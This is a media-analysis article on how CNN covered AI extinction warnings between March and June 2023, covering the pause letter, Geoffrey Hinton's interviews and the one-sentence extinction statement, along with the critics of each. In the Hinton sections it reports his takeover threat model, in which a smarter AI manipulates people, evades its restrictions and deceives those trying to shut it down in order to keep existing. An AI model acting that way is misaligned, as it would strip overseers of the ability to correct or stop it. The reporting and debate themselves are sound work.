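# CNN's coverage of AI extinction warnings, March to June 2023

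## The pause letter of March 2023 and CNN's first report

Between late March and mid-June 2023, the American news network CNN reported several public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. The first was an open letter asking AI companies to pause. Interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, followed in May. A one-sentence statement about extinction and a survey of chief executives came after that. CNN has a large audience and also supplies stories to local stations, so its framing (the choice of headline, lead, comparisons and sources) reached many people who never opened its website.

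### Background

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words. Its popularity set off a commercial race. According to WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its AI in the Bing search engine, while Google, which had kept its own models back over ethical concerns, hurried out a rival called Bard. In mid-March 2023 OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4, which scored highly on many academic tests but still made trivial logical errors. The pause letter became public two weeks later.

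Some people who signed the pause letter feared outcomes worse than errors. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans, for instance because systems more capable than people pursue goals that people can no longer correct. "Existential risk" also includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do or soon could, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. News stories use "skeptic" both for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction and for people who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, though someone can easily hold one view without the other.

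Other outlets republish CNN's stories as wire copy under CNN's byline. Its syndication arm, CNN Newsource (2026), advertises more than 1,000 local news partners and offers them "text and photos from CNN Wire", with feed options that include "set it and forget it". A brochure from CNN Newsource (2021) also put the number above 1,000, so the network was about that large when the letter appeared. No partner has to run any given story, so the figure measures possible reach.

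### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March, but most of the press saw it on 28 and 29 March. It opens by claiming that AI able to compete with human intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and cites twelve books and papers in a supporting footnote.

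The letter bases its argument on four questions. Two concern near-term harms, asking whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away all the jobs. The other two go much further, asking whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter says unelected technology executives must not make such decisions. It does not use the word "extinction", and its closest phrase is "replace us".

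The letter's main demand was that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the costly computation that produces a new model, so companies could have kept selling and improving their existing models. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It cited precedents that societies had chosen to halt, including human cloning and eugenics. OpenAI had written that at some point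 it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter said "that point is now".

### Kelly's story

Samantha Murphy Kelly of CNN Business wrote CNN's report, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023). The headline puts Musk, the most famous signatory, first, and a photograph of him ran with the text. The opening sentence attributes the appeal to "some of the biggest names in tech". After the correction described below, Musk is the only signatory the story names. It does not mention Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, or Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

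Kelly also calls the institute "a nonprofit backed by Musk", which is accurate but incomplete. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and the Musk Foundation's €3.5 million was its largest listed donation in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But the Future of Life Institute names Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor "by far", and Reuters corrected *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which had called the Musk Foundation the primary donor rather than a major one. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. A reader who saw CNN's headline, photograph and description of the institute could reasonably have thought the letter was Musk's project.

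Most of the story accurately summarizes the letter's proposals: a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, shared protocols, and a government moratorium as a fallback. The first sentence quotes the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", and a later passage quotes the letter's complaint about a race to build "digital minds" that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Kelly uses none of the four questions in the letter's next paragraph. CNN's readers therefore learned that the systems were hard to control, but not that the signatories were asking whether machines might replace people or whether humans might lose control of civilization.

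Kelly filled the gap with a paragraph saying that experts had grown concerned about biased responses, misinformation, consumer privacy, cheating students and upended professions. Neither bias nor privacy appears in the letter. The paragraph is fair background, and that week's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) listed bias and misinformation among the institute's reasons for a pause. But since nothing else in the story explains what the "profound risks" are, a reader would naturally take them to be these concerns. The story also named no critic of the letter and included no interviews.

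### The correction

A note at the foot of the story says that an earlier version listed Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as signatories. Both names were on the list at first, according to the note, but the institute later removed them. A copy of the story that passed through Google News on 30 March already has the correction, so CNN made it within about a day. The mistake mattered because OpenAI was the letter's main target, and Altman's signature would have meant that he wanted his own company to stop.

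Neither man had signed. Gorrell reported in *“Ja Rule” “Signed” The AI Open Letter Today* that both names stood at the top of the list before reporters with early copies were free to publish. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice president, told Gorrell that the two signatures "were fake" and that the institute had tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared anyway, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Other pranksters signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the letter got out on social media before the institute was ready to check names.

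CNN's note is correct, but saying that the executives "were initially listed" could suggest that they signed the letter and then withdrew. Neither Gates nor Altman signed it, and Hinton did not either. Gates publicly criticized the proposal a week later, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", a remark that Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) cited when he and Gates signed the extinction statement two months later.

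An open letter is hard to report on within a few hours because its news value lies largely in the names, which are the hardest part to check on the first day. A reporter can quote the text accurately, but can't rely on a signature from a web form until the signatory or the organizer confirms it. The text could also change. WIRED's story quotes the letter as asking for a halt to systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", but those words are missing from the final version, and OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5.

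Syndication makes such errors harder to fix, because each partner's site also has to be corrected. Kelly's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* is identical on the sites of KION, a California station, and ABC 17, a Missouri station, and both copies include the correction. It is unknown how many stations ran the first version.

### Same-day reports elsewhere

Other newsrooms had the same few hours to report on the letter. TIME published Perrigo's (2023) *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Fortune published Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Semafor published Capelouto's (2023) *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training*. Reuters' report survives in KSL's version, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, and the Boston station GBH carried a report from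 NPR.

| Report | Questions about replacement and loss of control | Critics of the letter | Doubtful signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Kelly | Omits them | None | Named Gates and Altman, then corrected |
| TIME, Perrigo | Quotes them in full | None | Says Altman's name appeared and vanished; could not verify every name |
| Reuters, via KSL | Omits them | Johanna Björklund | Institute's spokesman says Altman has not signed |
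| NPR, via GBH | Mentions catastrophic risks "out of the realms of science fiction" | James Grimmelmann | Relies on names the institute had confirmed |
| Fortune, Kahn | Paraphrases them | Andrew Ng, Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan | Names neither man |
| Semafor, Capelouto | Omits them | None | Writes of "apparent signatories" |

Other outlets also left out the critics or the most alarming passages, but CNN was unusual in doing both and also getting signatures wrong. Lack of time explains only part of this. Reuters had found Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who said that such statements "are meant to raise hype". Fortune published its story at 6:34 a.m. without critics and added three in an update the same day. CNN updated its story too, but the corrected version still includes no critic.

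Including a critic did not determine how a report framed the warning, either. NPR quoted Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who thought a pause was a good idea but found the letter vague, and then asked in a separate section, "Is this AI hysteria?" TIME presented the full warning and interviewed only people who had signed it.

### The objections and the answers

The most common complaint was that the letter advertised the technology it warned against. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that it "further fuels A.I. hype" and makes it harder to address the damage AI already does. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the letter's use of her 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", which was the first work cited in its first footnote. "Stochastic Parrots" criticized the rush to build ever larger language models. Bender said its concerns were concentrated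 power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, and had never been about AI that was "too powerful". The footnote is attached to the letter's sentence about "profound risks to society and humanity", so she was disputing evidence for the phrase CNN used in its lead.

On 31 March, Bender and three co-authors issued a joint reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Fox Business quoted this passage in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR, the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru founded, published the reply as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, with a summary that calls the harms "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies that deploy the systems. According to the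 text passed on in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (Axbom, 2023), the four were also dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed the letter and by its favorable press coverage.

Tegmark answered that a citation is offered as support for one sentence and does not imply that the cited researchers endorse the letter. That rule is reasonable but does not help much here, because Bender rejected that one sentence. The institute was more persuasive on present harms. Its FAQ called them "deeply concerning" and said that these and the longer-term risks were not mutually exclusive, and half of the letter's questions concern propaganda and jobs. On hype, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences of being right were too large to ignore. Narayanan's reply to this kind of argument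 was that the long-term concerns were valid but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms, a claim nobody could have tested in the first week.

Other critics worried about competition. Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, which ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* describes as an industry group with backing from Google among others. The center warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", and Castro said the signatories had no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. The institute replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may prove uncontrollable. But the letter calls for a pause of *at least* six months, and the institute admits in the same FAQ that the governance it wants "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months",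 which weakens its first point.

Critics also questioned whether a pause could work. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run would serve as a measure. Ng, a founder of modern deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it, which he thought would be worse. The letter asked for verification but gave no method. In June, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported Musk's admission that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause.

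## Geoffrey Hinton's interviews after leaving Google, May 2023

After the pause letter, the next warning that CNN reported came from Geoffrey Hinton, a well-known scientist speaking for himself. On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. CNN published its own story that day and interviewed him on air the next day.

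Hinton worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, loosely as a brain does. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* says this work underpins chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard. In a June 2023 interview with CNN, he dated the breakthrough to 2012, when two of his graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, cut the error rate on an image-recognition test from 25 percent to 15 percent. Sutskever later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, as Bennett and Cuevas note for PBS NewsHour. He was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

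Hinton's resignation carried weight because he had helped invent the technology and had changed his mind about it. He told the Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Still, his skill at building neural networks didn't guarantee that he could predict where they would lead, and by his own account he had already misjudged the timing once.

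### Korn's first story

Jennifer Korn's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* relied mostly on the Times interview, a tweet from Hinton and a statement in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him for a decade of contributions. Korn described the departure in the context of growing alarm that chatbots would spread misinformation and displace jobs. Kelly, who contributed to the story, had explained the pause letter in much the same way in March. Korn quoted Hinton's remark about machines getting smarter than people but didn't report what he feared might follow. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), which summarized the same Times article, reported that he thought AI might eventually get rid of humanity.

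Korn's story mentions a robot takeover only once, quoting a 2021 commencement address at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in which Hinton dismissed it as "a very long way off". He called lethal autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than a takeover. Korn cites the speech to show that he had spoken about AI's harms before he left Google. It is also the story's best evidence of how far his views had moved in two years, but she doesn't point out the reversal.

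CNN's web page, last updated on 3 May and preserved by Longterm Wiki, has a 78-second video above the text. In the video's title, the "Godfather of AI" warns that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The clip probably comes from the next day's interview, in which the anchor, not Hinton, brought up killing. Stations that took the wire copy received only the text, which was calmer.

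### The interview with Jake Tapper

Hinton appeared on *The Lead*, Jake Tapper's program, at 4:42 p.m. Eastern on 2 May. The broadcast transcript from CNN (2023) keeps the conversation in its original order, which CNN's written account changed.

Tapper first asked how AI could kill humans. Hinton answered that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from them. He said there were very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. (The rush transcript has "a few examples", which would reverse the meaning, but CNN's written story has "very few".) He said the system would also know how to program, so it would find ways around its restrictions and ways to get people to do what it wanted.

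The whole argument depends on AI becoming much smarter than people, which Hinton asserted on this program without giving reasons. He described it as something he had "suddenly realized", and Tapper did not ask what had convinced him. He argued briefly for the point about control, generalizing from experience without naming any cases. He also said that AI could manipulate people and evade restrictions because it learns from humans and can write code.

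Those reasons concern what a system could do, but Hinton did not explain why it would want something that people did not want. He did not really answer the question about killing either, since he described people losing control, which is an existential risk but need not lead to extinction. Later in May he told NPR's Allyn (2023) that smarter systems "might get bad motives", again without saying how. When Tapper interviewed him again on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), Hinton said that an AI has to keep existing to achieve the goals people give it, so if it believes that someone is trying to get rid of it, it will plan to deceive them. With that explanation, which Tapper's viewers did not hear in 2023, the argument no longer requires a malicious machine.

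Tapper next asked whether to "pull the plug". Hinton said it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem. He had no solution and wanted people to put a big effort into finding one. He didn't think anyone could stop the progress, and he had not signed the pause letter "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He also said it would be very hard to verify whether people had stopped.

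Hinton's objection does not quite fit the letter, which was addressed to all labs, not just American ones. His point about verification was stronger, because the letter had not solved that problem. But a few minutes later he told Tapper that China and the United States might agree on measures against an AI takeover, since both would lose from one, as they would from a nuclear war. Hoping for a joint agreement is consistent with refusing to stop alone, but such an agreement would also need verification, and Tapper did not ask how that would work.

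Little more than two hours before this interview, the stand-in anchor Lynda Kinkade wrongly said on CNN International's *Isa Soares Tonight* (2023) that Hinton was calling for a moratorium on AI. She asked her guest, Martha Lane Fox, president of the British Chambers of Commerce, whether there should be one. Like Hinton, Lane Fox opposed a pause, although CNN had brought her on as the less worried voice. She wanted regulation but thought a pause "misplaced", partly because China would not join it.

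Tapper then asked Hinton whether he regretted not having done more to support Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots" whom Google had forced out. Hinton replied that her concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious", and that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company. At the end of the interview, he said that the tech companies were most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

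Korn turned the interview into CNN's second written story, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. She kept nearly all of Hinton's reasoning about intelligence, manipulation and restrictions, so her readers learned much more about the danger than they had from the previous day's story. Hinton had admitted near the beginning of the interview that he had no solution, then described a possible agreement with China and a role for the companies. Korn moved the admission to the end of her story and left out the agreement and the companies' role. She also left out the question about killing and the exchange about Gebru. Her story is therefore more pessimistic about remedies than the interview and less lurid about the danger, and it does not tell readers that other former Google researchers had different worries.

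### The whistleblower framing

Hinton told Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry seriously about AI getting control over them. Korn's headline uses Hinton's words about blowing the whistle but describes it as something he "decided he had to" do. Tapper had introduced the idea a few questions earlier, when he called Gebru and others whistleblowers, and Hinton may have picked up the word from him.

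A whistleblower normally reveals an organization's hidden wrongdoing, and Hinton revealed none. In a tweet on 1 May, which Neowin reprinted in full, he complained that the Times had implied he left Google to criticize it. He wrote that the company "has acted very responsibly". A week later an interviewer asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months before, and he answered, "Not much, really." He explained that an employee who talks to the press ought to consider the employer's interests, and that he wanted to stop having to do so.

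Korn quoted the praise of Google in Hinton's tweet on 1 May, but left it out of the second story, whose headline quoted him about blowing the whistle. Someone who read only that story would have learned that a senior scientist had quit Google and blown the whistle, and could reasonably have supposed that Google had done something wrong. The headline quoted Hinton accurately but didn't make clear that he was warning the public about a whole technology.

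The word better described other people. Daily Dot reported that many people in tech were pointing to women, especially Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had raised concerns while working at Google and soon lost their jobs. Korn notes in her first story that Hinton was not the first Google employee to "raise a red flag", but her example is an engineer whom the company fired after he claimed that one of its AI systems had become sentient.

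### Wozniak on the same day

Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder and a signatory of the pause letter, was on *CNN This Morning* about eight hours before Hinton's interview. The anchor Poppy Harlow introduced him as worried, like Musk and Hinton (CNN, 2023). "You got a little bit wrong about me," Wozniak replied. He said he did not believe in living in fear, and that almost every technology brings both good and bad.

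Wozniak's examples were all of people misusing AI. Spammers would get better at stealing passwords, and swindlers would imitate a familiar voice to take advantage of someone's mother. He wanted some regulation and labels on AI-generated material, and he thought a human editor should always check what AI writes. Harlow read him Hinton's remark about machines getting smarter than people and asked whether Google and its competitors should slow down. Wozniak praised Hinton, agreed that there were concerns and went back to labeling. He had not signed the letter out of fear of a takeover, either. Fortune (2023) reported that he had signed because people he trusted were signing.

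CNN used Wozniak to support Hinton. Tapper played a clip of Wozniak saying that bad people would use AI for "really evil purposes" and told Hinton that it sounded as if he agreed, which he did. Korn wrote that Wozniak was "echoing concerns" about misinformation. The two men could agree about fraud, but laws against fraud would not address a system that its own makers could not control. Viewers who heard the two men as giving one warning would have missed that Wozniak never endorsed the claim about losing control.

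### What a longer interview allowed

On 9 May Hinton spoke to Hari Sreenivasan for nearly 18 minutes on *Amanpour and Company*, a PBS program made in collaboration with CNN. The transcript, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), contains his reasons for thinking that machines would overtake people, which were missing on 2 May.

Hinton gave three reasons. First, a Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of whether such systems understood anything. Second, chatbots knew thousands of times more than any person with only about a trillion connection strengths, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, so they seemed to have a better way of storing what they learned. Third, ten thousand copies of a model can each learn from different data and share what they learn by copying their connection strengths,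 at trillions of bits a second. People have to use sentences, which carry perhaps hundreds of bits a second.

The argument about sharing is the strongest, because it rests on a known difference between computers and brains and would hold for any future model of the same kind. The argument about storage is weaker, because chatbots learn from far more text than people do, and their greater knowledge does not prove that they learn better from each example. Hinton told CNN in June that a human would need thousands of years to see as much data as GPT had. Knowledge is also different from reasoning, at which Hinton had rated GPT-4 below people in a remark that Kinkade read out on 2 May.

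On Sreenivasan's program, Hinton also had time to separate the dangers. He said that the existential threat was "a very different threat" from lost jobs and fake videos. Governments should treat the fakes like counterfeit money, he said, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and does not say so. On job losses, he blamed the way society distributes wealth. He had no comparable remedy for loss of control, but he wanted funding to be split closer to 50-50 between developing AI and addressing its dangers. He roughly estimated the split at the time as 99 to 1.

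Hinton also changed his argument against the pause. He now called a pause "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful in medicine, weather forecasting and designing new materials for anyone to give it up, though he allowed that the letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention. He had been just as blunt with Reuters the week before, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as also saying that the existential risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now".

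He was also franker about uncertainty. He said it was possible that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", but that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He compared prediction to looking into fog, which is clear for a short distance and then becomes a wall, and he put the wall at about five years. The video's title, which was about killing humans, does not convey this uncertainty well. However, Sreenivasan did not press him on why a machine would seek control, and the program had no second guest to disagree.

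CNN's American audience heard much of this reasoning on 11 June, when Hinton spoke to Fareed Zakaria. He explained again how copies of a model share what they learn, and he strengthened his claim about control, saying that "we don't know any examples" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He dismissed one possible exception, dictators who are less clever than some of their subjects, because the gap is small. He also said that humans are aggressive because they evolved in small warring tribes, while people design AI and might be able to build strong ethical principles into it. If so, his generalization is weaker, because how living things treat one another is an uncertain guide to how machines would behave. Zakaria returned to Hinton in a September special, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023).

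### The replies

Korn quoted nobody in either story who disagreed with Hinton. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press focused on the disagreement in a report that Fortune carried on 3 May. He began with Hinton's remarks that day to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Hinton said that machines that could not pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". O'Brien then turned to three other researchers.

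Bengio said that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic, and that just saying "We're doomed" would not help. He worried most that people would use AI to destabilize democracies, spread disinformation and mount cyberattacks. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of modern chatbots, was skeptical of the extinction warnings. He said that such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning" and harmed practical policy work. Gomez ran an AI company, Cohere, which gave him a commercial reason to play down the risk, but Hinton was an investor in Cohere and still warned of the danger.

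Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She also said that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something further off. His longer interviews support the second complaint fairly well. He told Zakaria that the more immediate problems were "huge", but he listed unemployment, inequality, battle robots, fake news and political division, not the three problems Mitchell named.

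Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, helped organize protests inside Google over a military contract before leaving in 2019. She responded to Hinton's CNN interview in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Hinton had said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving. She replied, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong", but she thought that organizing from within was more effective. She found it "stunning" that he would deny that present harms were existential for the people who suffer them. The two used "existential" differently, since Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole.

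Whittaker was less convincing about the danger itself. She saw no evidence that AI models had "the spark of consciousness", but Hinton's argument did not depend on AI being conscious, and he told Sreenivasan that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". She also said people could still unplug the servers. That was true of the systems of 2023, but Hinton's point about manipulation was that a much more capable system might talk people out of it.

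In *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute described extinction warnings as science fiction "dressed up as science" and argued that imagined catastrophes divert attention from real ones. They wrote that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". They cited three present harms: recruitment software that favors men because it has learned that most computer experts are men; plausible but wrong answers from ChatGPT, which led the programmers' site Stack Overflow to ban its output; and data centers that use 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

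Mittelstadt and Wachter gave no reason for their forecast and did not address Hinton's argument about machines that share what they learn. The forecast has held up poorly. When Tapper asked Hinton in December 2025 whether he was more or less worried than in 2023, Hinton said probably more, because AI had progressed even faster than he had expected and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. Mittelstadt and Wachter's complaint about attention does not depend on the forecast, because people could neglect biased recruitment software whether or not machines ever outsmart them. However, they offered no evidence that warnings like Hinton's had caused such neglect.

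## The extinction statement of 30 May and CNN's follow-up stories in June

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's interview with Tapper. Hinton was one of more than 350 people who signed it. In 22 words, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask for a pause, a law or a safety test.

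Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times why the statement was so short in Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The center wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and he thought that a list of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a similar point from the statement's preamble, that people found it difficult "to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks".

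The one-sentence statement made no demands, so it avoided the pause letter's problems of definition and verification, but it also required nothing of the companies whose leaders signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading labs, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Bengio, Russell, Sutskever and professors from Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center confirmed signatories by email or in person, so CNN did not have to deal with false names as it had in March.

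### Brian Fung's story

CNN published *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* (Fung, 2023) at 9:33 a.m. Eastern. The headline was restrained, with "extinction" in quotation marks, but the first sentence went further, saying that industry leaders, academics "and even some celebrities" wanted to reduce the risk of "global annihilation". That phrase means much the same as extinction but suggests sudden violence, and the signatories had not described how people might die. In March Kelly had left out the pause letter's most alarming questions, but Fung could not leave out extinction because it was the statement's whole message.

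Fung named Altman, Hinton, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. He mentioned executives from Google DeepMind and Anthropic without naming them, and like Kelly he left out Bengio and Russell. He wrote of "dozens" of signatories, while Roose reported more than 350. Readers could easily have underestimated how many of the field's senior leaders had signed.

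Fung then cautioned that, according to AI experts he didn't name, society was "still a long way" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. He added, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the best chatbots largely reproduce patterns from their training data and "do not think for themselves". The signatories could have accepted that description, since the press release was about "advanced, future AI systems", and the limits of chatbots in May 2023 are weak evidence about their successors. The claim that artificial general intelligence was far off is relevant to the warning, but some of the most prominent signatories disputed it. Three paragraphs later, Fung quoted Hinton's realization that "these things are getting smarter than us", without pointing out the conflict.

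The story doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. It mentions misinformation and lost jobs instead, as CNN's earlier stories had. The center's website partly explained this by listing eight categories of risk, including AI-designed chemical weapons and artificial minds that escape human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) used that list the same day.

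Fung's only source on the argument itself was Hendrycks, who had tweeted that the signatories resembled atomic scientists "issuing warnings about the very technologies they've created". The comparison helps to explain why inventors might warn against their own work. It is less useful for judging how large the danger is, because two bombs in August 1945 had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas nobody had built the kind of AI that the signatories feared. In the press release, Hendrycks made a better comparison, to the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the bomb.

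Fung also reported Hendrycks's reply to people who thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Fung quoted none of those people, nor anyone who doubted that AI could cause extinction. CNN updated the story at 6:08 p.m., more than eight hours after publishing it, and the updated version still included no named skeptic of either kind.

### Doubts in other newsrooms

The Los Angeles Times story has a neutral headline, but its web address ends with the question "is it a marketing ploy". It reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz found the center's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. The paper noted that social media companies had also asked for regulation, and then had a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. It also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March, two months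 before the statement existed, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. None of this shows why anyone signed, but it told readers that the signatories might have something to gain. Government Technology reprinted the story as *Risk of Extinction from AI?*, with a headline that fairly called the warning "vague".

People with ties to the atomic scientists' legacy resisted Hendrycks's comparison. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, Goudarzi (2023) asked on 30 May why companies would keep improving a technology that frightened them. She quoted a tweet in which Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the extinction claim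 "BS" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were "real, existing risks". Those risks are real, but that doesn't show that AI poses none.

The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, was less hostile. In Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) he said that Goudarzi had simply reported differing views, and that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology.

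Roose noted that LeCun of Meta had not signed as of that Tuesday. He also gave a paragraph to unnamed skeptics who thought AI too immature to threaten humanity's existence, and observed that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how a catastrophe would happen. CNN called Hinton the "godfather" of AI without telling readers that LeCun, who shares the nickname, had not signed. Fung would have learned from the center's press release that Meta's leaders were absent.

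### Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier, one of the signatories Fung named, did not believe the claim in Fung's lead. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers "worth taking seriously" but no reason to panic. The headlines in The New York Times and on the BBC surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

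Schneier himself misread the statement. An essay that Low (2023) reposted in mid-June called the statement's wording deliberate, and the headlines that surprised Schneier reflected it accurately. Fung could not have known of his doubts on 30 May. But because the statement was only one sentence, people could sign it for different reasons, so the number of signatures is not a count of people who expected human extinction or even thought it possible.

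Schneier agreed with a response by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight. This was a guess, since the center had not asked signatories when they expected the danger. Politicians nevertheless treated the list as a settled expert judgment. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes his response for playing down deep divisions among experts, including over whether AI is on course to transform society at all.

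### Darcy's question

On 31 May, CNN published *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* by its media reporter, Darcy (2023). The headline continues, "Are we taking it seriously enough?" Whatever Darcy's answer, the question implies that the warning deserves serious attention and leaves open only how much.

Darcy also wrote CNN's media newsletter, Reliable Sources. Battelle Media's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment Is Bullshit* (2023) criticized the newsletter's response to the statement the same day, reproducing it as an example of journalists' "predictable paroxysm of hand-wringing" and calling the newsletter a good barometer of "media groupthink". Fast Company Middle East's *The media has to be extra careful when covering AI*, a commentary on that week's reporting mistakes, also complained of "credulous coverage". The complaint fits CNN's first day better than the press in general,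 because the Los Angeles Times, the Bulletin and Salon had all printed objections from named people within a day of the statement.

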